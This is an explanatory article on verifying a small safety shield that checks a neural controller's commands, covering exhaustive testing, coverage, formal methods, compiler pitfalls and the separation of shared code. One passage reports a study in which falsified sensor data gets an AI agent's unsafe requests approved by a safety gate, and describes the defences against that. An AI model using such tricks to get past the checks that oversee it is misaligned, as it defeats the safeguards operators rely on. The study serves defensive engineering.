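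The two-bit counter replaces the value `fresh` in the shield's code. It counts consecutive periods without a new command, and the shield brakes when the count reaches 3. An outdated sensor reading sets the counter to 3 immediately. If the designer also adds the stored bit that stops the brake from chattering, the test takes nearly six minutes.

### What to check in each case

A test also needs a rule for deciding whether each output is correct. For the cart, the delay distance plus the braking distance must not exceed *d*, the distance to the stop. With distances in millimetres and speed *s* in millimetres per second, this means 0.02·*s* + *s*²/4000 ≤ *d*. Multiplying by 4,000 gives *s*(*s* + 80) ≤ 4000·*d*, which contains no fractions or square roots.

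```
// Runs for every d, v, p and n. Units: mm and mm/s.
// n = periods in a row without a new command, 0 to 3

ok(s):  return s <= 0 or s*(s + 80) <= 4000*d

u = shield(d, v, p, n)
if n == 3 or p < -4000 or p > 4000 or not ok(v):
                  require u == FULL_BRAKE
else if ok(p):    require u == p
else:             require ok(u) and not ok(u + 1)
```

The shield must brake fully when the command is stale or invalid, or when the cart is too fast. It must leave safe commands unchanged and reduce an unsafe command to the highest speed allowed. At 250 mm that speed is 960 mm/s, because 960 × 1,040 is 998,400, which is under the permitted 1,000,000, while 961 × 1,041 is 1,000,401, which exceeds it.

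The last line has to check more than whether the output is within the limit, because a shield that turned a command of 968 mm/s into full speed in reverse would pass that simpler check.

The test never reads the shield's own table of speed limits. If it did, a wrong entry would affect both the output and the expected answer, and all 17 billion tests would pass. Ideally, someone who has not seen the shield's code writes the rule. According to LLVM's *math.h*, the developers of the C library in LLVM, a widely used compiler project, similarly compare their functions with separately written libraries such as GNU MPFR. For versions that process several numbers at once, LLVM's *Add exhaustive tester for SIMD math routines* instead uses the library's ordinary functions as the reference. This is convenient, but it misses any error that the two versions share.

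*Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) repeats an older observation that exhaustive testing can serve as a proof. Such a test proves that the shield obeys the rule written in the test, so the few lines of test code that state the rule deserve as careful a review as the shield itself.

### From single steps to runs of any length

The cart's shield runs 360,000 times an hour, and nobody can test every sequence of inputs it could receive in that time. But *BTP 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its reviewers, calls for tests to cover "every possible sequence of inputs" if they are to rule out hidden design errors. Mathematical induction makes it possible to cover every sequence for a shield that stores very little.

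The shield's output depends only on its current inputs and the counter. A separate function updates the counter, and it has 16 cases: four old values, with or without a new command, and with a current or outdated sensor reading. Suppose developers have tested all 16 updates and all 17 billion checks. The counter starts at 3, so the cart brakes until the first command arrives. Whatever the inputs are in the first period, the developers have tested that case, and the counter's next value is one of the four they tested. The same is true of every later period, so a run of any length consists entirely of tested steps.

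Testing every input does not prove a shield correct if the shield has memory that the developers overlooked. If a routine stores the previous output in a hidden variable, the same inputs can produce different outputs at different times, and the test may have recorded only the correct one. Developers can rule this out by listing every variable that the compiled shield can write to.

Testing is harder when the tester can't set the stored values directly. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) tests such programs by feeding in sequences of inputs and comparing the outputs with those of a reference model. Its tests are exhaustive for a chosen requirement, but only if the program is deterministic and has no more than an assumed number of states. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that developers of safety-critical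 systems must have the source code available, so they can use static analysis to check assumptions about it.

### What coverage measures miss

Most programs have too many inputs for exhaustive testing, so developers judge whether they have tested enough by measuring coverage, which is how much of the program a set of tests has exercised. Hayhurst (2001) stresses in a NASA tutorial that coverage is a measure and not a kind of test.

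*Statement coverage* is complete when every statement has run at least once. *Branch coverage*, also called decision coverage, is complete when every decision has come out both true and false. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) also looks at the separate conditions inside a decision, and requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Consider the shield's decision to brake:

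`brake = (n == 3) or (v > limit[d])`

Three tests at a distance of 250 mm, where the limit is 960 mm/s, achieve full MC/DC:

| Test | n | v (mm/s) | n == 3 | v > limit[d] | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 496 | false | false | Do not brake |
| B | 0 | 1,000 | false | true | Brake |
| C | 3 | 496 | true | false | Brake |

Tests A and B alone achieve branch coverage. But if the programmer had typed `n == 4` by mistake, both would pass, and the cart would never brake for a stale command. Test C exposes the mistake. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) describes this weakness of branch coverage in general terms. Once a decision has been both true and false, branch coverage requires no further testing of its logic.

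If the programmer had written `v > limit[d] + 30`, all three tests would still pass, because 1,000 is more than 990, and MC/DC would still be complete. But the cart could travel at 984 mm/s, 250 mm from the stop, without triggering the brake. The exhaustive test would fail at 968 mm/s, the first speed step above the limit. The three tests also read only one of the table's 4,096 entries, so they would miss an error in any other entry.

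MC/DC requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of conditions. A decision with 10 conditions has 1,024 combinations, and *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) calls MC/DC a practical compromise for this reason. For such a decision, Kvalsvik (2025), in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*, gives a minimum of 11 tests for the strict form of MC/DC and 7 for a relaxed form that finds errors about equally well. Kvalsvik added a measurement of the relaxed form to GCC, a compiler many embedded developers already use.

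Coverage of physical situations has the same weakness as code coverage. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) divides the starting positions of a robot's needle into cells and counts how many cells the tests reach. It warns that this count cannot guarantee safety, so it adds a separate check of every simulated movement.

Coverage is still worth measuring during an exhaustive test, because a branch that never runs is either dead code or depends on an input the tester forgot to include.

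### When there are too many inputs

Some shields have too many possible inputs to test every one. The lane-keeping filter that Kamaldar timed on an ESP32-S3 uses four measurements and two commands. As 32-bit numbers, these six values have 2¹⁹² possible combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

The easiest way to make exhaustive testing practical is to split the shield into functions that developers can test separately. Suppose the cart's distance, speed and command arrive as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Three small functions can each convert one of them to its short integer form or report it as invalid. Testing one conversion on every value, including NaN and infinity, takes 43 seconds. Testing all three conversions and the main check takes five minutes, while testing every combination of the original inputs would take 25 trillion years. This works because each conversion reads only its own input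 and the main check never receives the original numbers.

Developers can also group inputs that the program treats alike. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* derives such groups from the conditions in a model of the program. In its example, all inputs in which the variable pwr is zero form one group, whatever the values of the other input variables. A few tests for each group are enough only if the real code treats the whole group as the model does.

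*Bounded model checking* turns the question into a logical formula. The tool encodes each step of the program in terms of bits, up to a limited number of loop passes, and adds the claim that the program breaks a requirement. A solver then looks for inputs that make the formula true. Any solution is a failing case. If there is none, the requirement holds for every input within the loop limit. The cart's check has no loops, so the result covers every possible input.

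*CBMC* (2023) describes a tool of this kind for C programs. The tool can also generate test inputs for MC/DC, and the paper demonstrates this on the climb control of a drone's autopilot. *Continuous Verification of Large Embedded Software using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (2009) combines model checking with splitting. It isolates single functions in the software of a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and replaces the fixed values in existing tests with arbitrary ones.

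*Abstract interpretation* calculates with ranges instead of single values. If *v* lies between −4,000 and 4,000, then *v* + 80 lies between −3,920 and 4,080, and the product of the two lies within ±16,320,000. This range fits in a 32-bit integer, so the multiplication cannot overflow for any input. The range is wider than necessary because the analysis treats the two factors as unrelated, while the product's true minimum is only −1,600. Overly wide ranges can cause false alarms, but a sound analysis detects every error of the kind it checks for.

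A *machine-checked proof* is a mathematical argument in which a computer has verified every step. In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) used Lean, a language for programming and proving theorems, to write a safety monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor uses the distance to a person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal to assign one of four risk levels, from safe to emergency. It then lets the robot continue, slows it down, or orders a protective or emergency stop.

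Rashid's main theorems show that, for every configuration and every state, the monitor never chooses an action that its policy forbids, lets the robot continue at full speed only when the risk level is "safe", and always chooses the mildest permitted action. These results are limited because they cover only the step from risk level to action. A table of four levels and four actions describes that step completely, and a person could check its 16 entries by hand.

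It is harder to check whether the risk level is right. Rashid proves that an additional violation never lowers the risk level, and that seven example scenarios give the expected levels. Users must still choose and justify the thresholds for distance, speed and force.

LeanSafeHRC's most useful feature is that the definitions in its proofs are also the program that runs, so nobody has to show that a separate implementation matches them. However, Rashid has run the monitor only on example states, without a physical robot or live sensors. Lean programs also normally rely on a runtime library that uses a heap. A developer who rewrote the monitor in C to avoid this would have to show that the C code matches the definitions in the proofs.

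| Method | What a clean result establishes | Is the checked code the code on the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive test | The output obeys the test's rule for every input and stored state | Yes, if the test runs the shipped machine code on the same processor |
| Separate tests of small functions | The same for each function, and for the whole if the parts fit together | As above |
| Bounded model checking | The requirement holds for every input, up to the loop limit | Usually the C source, so a compiler error could escape |
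| Abstract interpretation | Certain errors, such as overflow, cannot occur for any input | Usually the C source |
| Machine-checked proof | The stated theorems hold for every input they cover | Only if the device runs the proved definitions, and then only if the compiler is correct |

Much larger programs have machine-checked proofs too. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) cites the proof of seL4, a small operating system core. It adds that automatic verification usually scales badly as the number of inputs and states grows and requires a formal model, whereas tests can run on the real system. For a shield as small as the cart's, exhaustive testing is simpler and assumes less.

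### Checking a network at every grid point

Enumeration can also catch a neural network's errors if the network only receives inputs from a fixed grid. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for aircraft collision avoidance. The planned system, ACAS X, looks up its advice to pilots in tables that need at least 4 GiB of memory even in reduced form, but current flight computers have about 512 MB.

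Christensen and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the program first checks for a stored correction and runs the network only if there is none.

| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
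|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined program matches the tables at every grid point, however poor the networks are. A worse network only needs more corrections, which already take up over 99% of the vertical system's memory. But the corrections work for only one set of weights, so developers must repeat the whole comparison after retraining.

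Agreement at the grid points does not by itself guarantee agreement between them. The functions *f*(*x*) = 0 and *g*(*x*) = sin(π*x*) agree at every whole number but differ by 1 at *x* = 0.5. Similarly, a network could give the right advice for an intruding aircraft at bearings of 0 and 9 degrees, two neighbouring grid points, and the wrong advice at 4 degrees.

The DLR program avoids running the network between grid points by rounding each real situation to the nearest one, so it gives the advice for 0 degrees when an intruder is at 4 degrees. The original tables interpolate between grid points instead. The comparison did not address whether the advice for 0 degrees suits 4 degrees. Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier study that used formal verification to compare the network and table over 304,000 boxes of the input space, including the points between grid points. That study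 considered only one time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

The cart's shield also rounds its inputs, but rounding down is provably safe there because the permitted speed rises with distance. The limit for 250 mm is also safe at 250.7 mm. A bearing has no safe rounding direction, since rounding it either way could change "turn left" to "turn right". If the output varies smoothly, a designer can instead prove a limit on how fast it changes. If it changes by at most 2 per unit of input and the grid points are 1 unit apart, every output is within 1 of the output at the nearest tested point.

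### Testing the shipped program on its own processor

An exhaustive test on a desktop computer does not guarantee that the microcontroller will give the same results. Gladman and colleagues warn that the same binary can give different results on different hardware. For example, the instructions that approximate 1/*x* and 1/√*x* can return different results on Intel and AMD processors. Some libraries also choose different code for different processors. LLVM's exhaustive tester came with a correction for a small error in the exponential function that occurs only on processors without a combined multiply-and-add instruction. Integer arithmetic avoids these differences, but the microcontroller's compiler may still contain errors that the desktop compiler does not.

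The cart's shield is small enough to test on its own chip. If each test takes 100 clock cycles, including the shield, the test's rule and the loop around them, a 72 MHz processor completes 720,000 tests a second. All 17 billion cases then take 6.6 hours, so the full test can run overnight. With steps of 1 mm/s instead of 8 mm/s, it would take nearly 18 days, so the shorter inputs are worth the small loss of precision.

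The chip should generate the inputs itself, because sending them over a serial link at one million bits per second would take about 10 days. The test program must also call exactly the machine code that will ship, because a compiler may rearrange the shield's code when it compiles it together with the test loop. The developer can compile the shield once, place it at the same fixed address in both the test program and the product, and check that the bytes match.

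The same run can record the shield's longest execution time. This observed maximum covers every input, so only hardware states that did not occur during the run, such as different cache contents or a delay on the memory bus, could make the shield slower.

### Errors that survive an exhaustive test

The most serious error that exhaustive testing can miss is a wrong requirement. Suppose a greasy rail reduces the cart's braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s². All 17 billion tests still pass, because the shield and the test rule both use 2 m/s². But a cart moving at the permitted 0.96 m/s when it is 250 mm from the stop will hit the stop at 0.48 m/s, even under full braking.

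Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that the US nuclear regulator accepted tests of every input combination for one module in the EPR, a reactor design. The module decides which of several commands reaches a pump or valve. Because of these tests, the applicant did not have to analyse what would happen if a software error disabled all copies of the module at once. But Oak Ridge cautions that such testing does not make software error-free if its specification is wrong, and quotes a finding that mistakes in requirements cause far more failures than bugs in code. Oak Ridge also found that people disagree about what "100% testing" means, so developers should state exactly which cases they ran.

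Testing every input also misses timing faults. The test loop calls the shield directly and waits for its output, so a correct command passes even if it would reach the motor 30 milliseconds late. The loop also holds the inputs steady, but in the cart an interrupt might change the distance value while the shield is reading it.

Hardware can also fail after the test. On ARM processors, the instructions "branch if greater" and "branch if less or equal" differ in a single bit, so one flipped bit in memory can make the shield brake at safe speeds and fail to brake at dangerous ones.

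*Fault injection* shows how the system responds to such failures. Developers freeze the network, unplug a sensor, stop the shield's timer or flip bits in memory, and check whether the brake engages in time. They should also plant errors in the shield, such as the extra 30 mm/s, to confirm that the exhaustive test detects them.

Some fault-injection tests can be exhaustive too. The speed-limit table has 65,536 bits, and developers can flip each one in a copy of the table to confirm that a checksum detects the change. But a bit in working memory can flip at any of 72 million clock cycles in a second, so developers can test only a sample of those flips.

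## Why should the shield share no code with the inference engine?

Harm normally occurs only when the network proposes a dangerous command and the shield fails to block it. If the shield shares code with the inference engine, a single mistake in that code can cause both errors at once.

### Cascading and common-cause failures

A *cascading failure* occurs when one part's failure causes another to fail, such as when the inference engine overwrites the shield's stored distance. In a *common-cause failure*, two parts fail for the same reason without affecting each other. For example, if the network and the shield both rely on one distance sensor and it reads too high, both use the wrong distance.

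*Freedom from interference* means that no cascading failure from one part to another can break a safety requirement. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, explains that without it, a program combining parts built with different degrees of rigour is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. The guideline lists memory, timing and communication as the ways one part can disturb another. Developers can prevent the disturbance or detect it early enough to reach a safe state.

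Freedom from interference does not prevent common-cause failures. Memory protection and separate processors can stop the shield and the inference engine from overwriting each other's memory, but if both contain the same wrong conversion factor, both will be wrong at once.

### What a common cause costs

Call every situation that needs a correct response a demand, such as an approach to the end stop. Suppose the network fails on one demand in 1,000 and so does the shield. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each side's failures have a common cause that affects both:

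common cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

coincidence: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

The total joint failure rate is about 0.000051, or one in 20,000 demands, about 50 times the rate for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so eliminating every other failure on both sides would reduce the joint rate by less than 2%. The common share would have to drop from 5% to 0.1% before common causes produced joint failures as rarely as coincidence does.

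The 5% is only an illustration, and the true share is hard to measure for software. ZVEI notes that, unlike hardware, software does not wear out and so does not fail with a certain probability. A fault in the code either breaks a safety requirement or doesn't. The "one in 1,000" is therefore how often the machine encounters a situation that triggers a fault, and it can change when the machine moves to a different building.

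### Five ways shared code defeats a shield

Suppose engineers replace the cart's distance sensor with one that counts in half-millimetres, but nobody updates the shared function that converts the counts to millimetres. When the cart is 250 mm from the stop, the network and the shield both receive a distance of 500 mm. The network doesn't slow the cart, and the shield allows 1.37 m/s instead of 0.96. Even if the cart brakes fully from that point, it hits the stop at 1.0 m/s. The shield would have held the cart to 0.96 m/s if only the network had used the wrong conversion, and a well-trained network would normally have braked in time if only the shield had used it.

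A shared header, a file of definitions that several programs include, can cause a similar failure. After trials on a dry rail, the network's developers raise the braking figure in the header from 2 to 3 m/s². The next build of the shield uses the new figure to calculate its speed limits and allows 1.17 m/s at 250 mm. On a slippery rail the brakes still deliver only 2 m/s², so the cart hits the stop at 0.67 m/s. If the exhaustive test includes the same header, all 17 billion cases pass. The shield therefore needs its own constants, in a file that only the shield's developers can change.

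Sharing a maths library with the inference engine is a problem because inference often favours speed over accuracy. Suppose a shield calculates its speed limit with a square root at run time, and a library update introduces a faster square root whose result is 2% too high. The limit at 250 mm rises from 0.96 to 0.98 m/s, and the cart hits the stop at 0.2 m/s. The cart's lookup table avoids this risk while the cart is running. Some of the neural safety filters that Kamaldar timed are exposed to it because they call the C library for exponentials and similar functions.

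Two correct programs can corrupt each other's results if both use the same static array at once. Suppose the network's software calls the shield's function to predict whether the shield will intervene. On a dual-core chip, this call can overlap with the shield's own call on the other core. A lock would prevent this, but the shield would have to wait for the network's software to release it.

The last route is a shared build. If developers compile and link the network and the shield as one program, a larger network can move the shield's functions to new addresses. A compiler that optimizes across the whole program may also change their instructions. The earlier tests and timing analysis apply only to the old binary, so developers would have to repeat them after every model update. With weekly updates, the cart's 6.6-hour test alone would take 343 hours a year. It is better to keep the shield's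 tested binary unchanged, in its own region of flash memory, when the network changes.

The linker can reveal hidden dependencies between the shield and the inference engine. ZVEI suggests listing the few safety functions and data that untrusted code may use, putting empty versions of them in a dummy module, and linking the untrusted code with that module. The linker then reports every reference to other safety code as undefined. Similarly, linking the shield without the inference engine exposes any references from the shield to the engine. Neither check finds copied source code or stray pointers at run time.

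### How a compiler option can remove the shield's check

Developers who want fast inference often compile with -ffast-math. *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (kristerw, 2021) explains that in GCC this option turns on several others. One of them, -ffinite-math-only, lets the compiler assume that no calculation will produce NaN or infinity. The compiler may then replace a comparison with another that gives the same result for ordinary numbers.

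The cart's shield rejects an invalid command with this condition:

`not (p >= -4000 and p <= 4000)`

For every ordinary number, it is equivalent to:

`p < -4000 or p > 4000`

But every comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN command passes the rewritten check. The shield then tests whether *p* is greater than the speed limit. That comparison is also false, so the shield returns NaN as an approved command. The source code still contains the correct check, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong.

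Calling the standard function isnan may not help either. According to *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?*, a discussion among compiler developers, GCC replaces isnan(*x*) with 0 ("no") under this option, while Intel's and Microsoft's compilers keep the test. Some participants argued that a programmer who chooses the option has promised that NaN never occurs. Others replied that testing a value is not arithmetic, and that removing the test leaves programmers unable to check their data. Both positions are reasonable for ordinary software, but a shield should not depend on which one its compiler follows.

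The check has to come before the conversion to integers, so converting first does not avoid the problem. ARM's floating-point hardware converts NaN to 0. Without the check, a NaN command would stop the cart, which is harmless, but a NaN speed reading would make a moving cart appear stationary, and the overspeed brake would never come on. Testing the conversion on all 4.3 billion inputs would reveal this, unless the test program used isnan to determine the correct result and the developers compiled it with the same option.

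GCC's -ffast-math option can affect even code compiled without it. When GCC links a program with this option on a 64-bit PC processor under Linux, it adds start-up code that makes the processor treat extremely small numbers as zero. *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!* (moyix, 2022) shows that a shared library built this way changes the arithmetic of the whole process that loads it, even if the library contains only one empty function. In a scan of about 2.4 million libraries from Python's package index, moyix found the start-up code in 5,830, which came from 49 packages, including the inference engine CTranslate2.

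Microchip's compiler documentation, *7.8.3.1 Optimization*, gives a similar warning. One option in this group can bring in start-up files that change the floating-point settings. The same fault affected Java programs. Haley (2022), in *DSO created with -ffast-math breaks Java floating-point arithmetic*, calls it insidious because the results are only slightly inaccurate and people don't notice.

In a shield, the error can be large. The projection formula adds *w* · max(0, *c* − *w*·*p*)/|*w*|² to the proposed command. Suppose there is one actuator, the command is safe, and *w* is 10⁻²⁰. The correction should be zero, because the numerator is zero and |*w*|² is 10⁻⁴⁰. But in 32-bit arithmetic, 10⁻⁴⁰ is a number that the start-up code turns into zero. The shield then divides zero by zero and replaces a safe command with NaN. Its test for *w* = 0 does not catch this, because *w* is not zero.

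Developers can defend against this in several ways:

- Compile and link the shield as a separate program, with its own options. If it shares a process with the inference engine, separate compilation protects its comparisons but not the processor's settings.
- Stop the build if the option is on. The compiler then defines the name `__FAST_MATH__`, which the source code can check for, as a user proposes in GCC's *Problems with -ffast-math and isnan*. This catches the option when it applies to the shield's own files, but not when it applies only to linking.
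- Look for -Ofast too, since it switches on -ffast-math. Moyix found that adding -fno-fast-math did not cancel it.
- Test the number's bits as an integer. In a 32-bit floating-point number, the eight exponent bits are all 1 only for NaN and infinity, and no floating-point option affects an integer comparison.

### Ariane 5: two units with the same software

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to two units that measured the rocket's motion, an active one and a backup, which ran identical software on identical hardware.

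The software tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, to a 16-bit integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the maximum such an integer can hold. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit did the same within a 72-millisecond cycle. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart. The two units failed from a common cause, and the failure then cascaded to the computer that relied on them.

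The faulty calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the value had never overflowed. They had identified seven conversions that might overflow but protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. The board observed that the design allowed for random hardware faults. An identical backup is a sensible defence against those, but it does not protect against a design error that both copies share.

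### Toyota: control and fail-safes in one task

In 2013 Michael Barr, an embedded-software expert, testified for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma trial about a 2005 Camry that had accelerated and crashed. He said that one software task both calculated the throttle command and contained several of the fail-safe functions. If corrupted memory stopped that task, the throttle could stay open with those fail-safes no longer running. Barr also testified that the watchdog would not reliably detect that the task had stopped. The jury found against Toyota and awarded 3 million dollars in compensation.

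NASA engineers had studied the same model's electronic throttle for the US road safety regulator and reported in 2011 that they found no electronic flaw that could explain the large, dangerous throttle openings in drivers' complaints. They added that this lack of proof did not rule out the system as the cause. The case does not establish that software caused the crash, because a jury's verdict is not an engineering finding.

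Barr's objection to the design does not depend on what caused the crash, because a safety function inside the task it guards stops when that task stops. The shield should therefore never be a function that the inference engine's task calls after each inference.

### Does writing everything separately make failures independent?

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, used the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile defence system. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs.

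In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six versions of the program never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Several programmers mistakenly compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not after rounding.

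Separate versions still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. If failures were independent, a pair would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. The pairs behaved roughly as if 2% of failures had a common cause, so the 5% in the earlier calculation is plausible.

A second programmer who rewrites the cart's unit conversion may therefore misread the same line of the sensor's manual. Checking the distance by a different method is a better safeguard than having someone else write the code. For example, a switch mounted on the rail 1 metre from the stop lets the shield compare its distance reading with the true distance every time the cart passes. The shield and the network already differ more than the 27 versions did, because a lookup table and a trained network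 solve the same problem differently, but they can still share wrong assumptions about the brakes, the load or the sensor.

### When is sharing reasonable?

Sharing code has advantages. Developers maintain one function instead of two, and a correction applies to both the shield and the inference engine. Separate copies can also become inconsistent. If the network learned to brake at 2 m/s² but the shield uses 1.8, the shield's speed limit at 250 mm is 0.91 m/s instead of 0.96, and it intervenes on every fast approach. Operators may then see the shield as a nuisance and look for a way to switch it off.

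Developers can also build the shared part as rigorously as the shield. ZVEI describes a design in which all the software meets the highest integrity level that any part of it needs. This avoids the work and running time of keeping parts separate, and it improves the quality of the less critical software. But it takes more effort and is difficult with third-party software whose development history is unknown. Errors can also still spread, because rigorous development does not guarantee error-free code. ZVEI considers this design typical where much of the software is safety-related. A neural controller is usually the opposite, with a tiny shield and a large inference engine from another supplier.

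Sharing source code can work well, however, for a small component. A checksum function is a good candidate because it rarely changes, stores nothing between calls and is easy to test thoroughly. The shield and the inference engine should each compile their own copy of the source, so that neither depends on the other's build or memory. An error in the source could still affect both, but thorough testing makes that unlikely.

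Sometimes the shield and the network have to share code. If the cart has only one distance sensor, both depend on the code that reads it. That code should belong to the shield, meet the shield's integrity level and pass a copy of each reading to the network, so that the shield never depends on the network's code. Developers can apply the same rule to limits by training the network with the shield's published limits and a small margin, which prevents mismatches between the two.

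### May the shield use the network's outputs?

A shield with little information has to be cautious, and the neural network may have the information the shield lacks. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off in self-driving cars. Its safety layer finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a geometric method, and brakes if the neural driving system has missed one. The safety layer doesn't know where the lanes are, so it may also brake for a car parked safely beside the road. The neural system does detect lanes, but according to the paper, safety standards do not allow a safety layer to use such unverified information.

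Bansal and colleagues draw the car's software as a graph in which arrows show where information flows and where faults can spread. They then ask which neural outputs the safety layer can use without losing its protection against a faulty neural obstacle detector:

| Where the neural output comes from | May the safety layer use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A function with no path to or from the obstacle detector, such as lane detection | Yes | A fault in the obstacle detector cannot reach the safety layer through it |
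| A function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as image preparation | No | One fault could blind both the detector and the safety layer |
| A function that uses the obstacle detector's results | Excluded | It could create a loop, which their analysis does not cover |

The cart's shared unit conversion belongs in the second row.

Researchers tested a neural driving system in a simulator on its own, with a safety layer, and with a version of that layer that also used lane information. They ran each design ten times and made the neural system miss an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the neural system alone crashed every time, while both versions of the safety layer always stopped the car. When the obstacle was beside the lane, no design crashed, but the car finished its route in only one of ten runs with the original safety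 layer, compared with seven of ten with the version that used lane information.

The permission in the first row protects against a faulty obstacle detector only while lane detection is correct. If both are wrong, the safety layer may ignore an obstacle directly ahead. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this case and that their design is then riskier than the original. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, much like a car with faulty brakes.

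But their definition of independence requires only that no path connect the two functions, which can still share a common source. In the tested system, one neural driving model detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser data, so a bad image or a fault in the inference engine could corrupt both outputs. The experiment could not reveal this because it assumed correct lane detection throughout. A shield that must survive any failure of the inference engine cannot treat anything the engine calculates as independent.

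The shield and the network can exchange information more safely in two ways. First, the shield can use the network's output, but only to become stricter. If a network estimates that the cart's load is unusually heavy, the shield may lower its speed limit, and a wrong estimate then slows the cart without making it less safe. Second, the shield can send information to the network. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer send its constraints to the driving software, which could then propose a new action for the safety layer to check. In a second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way by steering around the obstacle instead of stopping.

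### May both sides use the same evidence?

Even with entirely separate code, a shield can be misled by data it shares with the controller. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulated power grid with 26 solar installations. An AI agent or another program asks to let some installations export more power. A safety gate approves the request only if its model of the grid predicts that no voltage will rise more than 5% above nominal. The gate and the agent rely on the same estimate of the grid's current state, which is based partly on data from the solar installations.

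Xia simulated an attacker who falsifies solar data just enough to hide a dangerous voltage without triggering the usual tests for bad data. The gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests without the attack, but approved 95% of them under it. Asking the same solar installations for fresh readings hardly helped, because the attacker falsified those too. A gate that also read up to four electricity meters outside the attacker's control, and first tried out part of the requested change, approved only 3.1% of the unsafe requests.

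How the gate used the meters mattered as much as having them. When Xia added the four readings to the estimate, the false data still affected it, so the readings removed only about a sixth of the error. The gate approved 32% of unsafe requests when it merged the readings into the estimate and 8% when it used them directly to recalculate the voltage, with both methods adjusted to reject about the same share of safe requests.

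The cart's shield has to make the same choice if the shared reading is 500 mm and an independent sensor measures 250 mm. Averaging them gives 375 mm and a speed limit of 1.19 m/s. If the independent sensor is right, the cart then hits the stop at 0.71 m/s. Using the smaller distance gives the safe limit of 0.96 m/s.

With independent evidence, the gate rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate, although Xia had chosen requests close to the voltage limit. The cart would similarly slow down whenever either sensor read too low.

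Xia then designed attacks against the improved gate and found another shared input. The gate measured the present voltage independently but still used the solar data to predict how much the request would raise it. An attack that exploited this got 87% of unsafe requests approved. Xia changed the prediction to start from the export limits that the operator had set, and the approval rate fell to 20%. Likewise, an independent distance sensor is not enough for the cart if the shield takes its braking figure from the network's software.

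## How much hardware must separate the shield from the inference engine?

Two programs that share no code can still fail together if they run on the same processor, because one crash, power dip or stray write can stop both. How much separation a shield needs depends on which of these faults it must survive. Engineers have six main options, from an ordinary function call to an electrical circuit that contains no software.

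### From a function call to a hard-wired limiter

In the weakest arrangement, a single task runs the network and then calls the shield. The shield corrects bad commands, but it stops when the task stops, as in the Toyota design that Barr criticised. A stray write by the inference engine can also change any of the shield's variables.

If the shield runs as a separate task with a higher priority than the network, it can run on time even if the network hangs. A *memory protection unit* (MPU), a circuit found in many microcontrollers, protects the shield's data. It checks each of the processor's memory accesses against a short list of permitted regions, and the operating system loads a different list when it switches tasks. If the network tries to write to the shield's data, the processor raises a fault, and the operating system can stop the network and apply the brake. The network must run in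 the processor's unprivileged mode, because privileged code could rewrite the list or switch off interrupts.

A memory protection unit (MPU) checks only the processor's own memory accesses. Many chips also have a direct memory access (DMA) controller, which copies data without the processor. If the network's software can program that controller, it can overwrite the shield's memory despite the MPU. The shield and the network also depend on the same operating system, so an error there can stop both.

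A *hypervisor* divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The network can run under Linux in one virtual machine while the shield runs under a small real-time system in another. The shield then keeps running even if Linux crashes or an attacker takes control of Linux. The hypervisors most suitable for shields permanently assign each processor core, memory region and device to one virtual machine.

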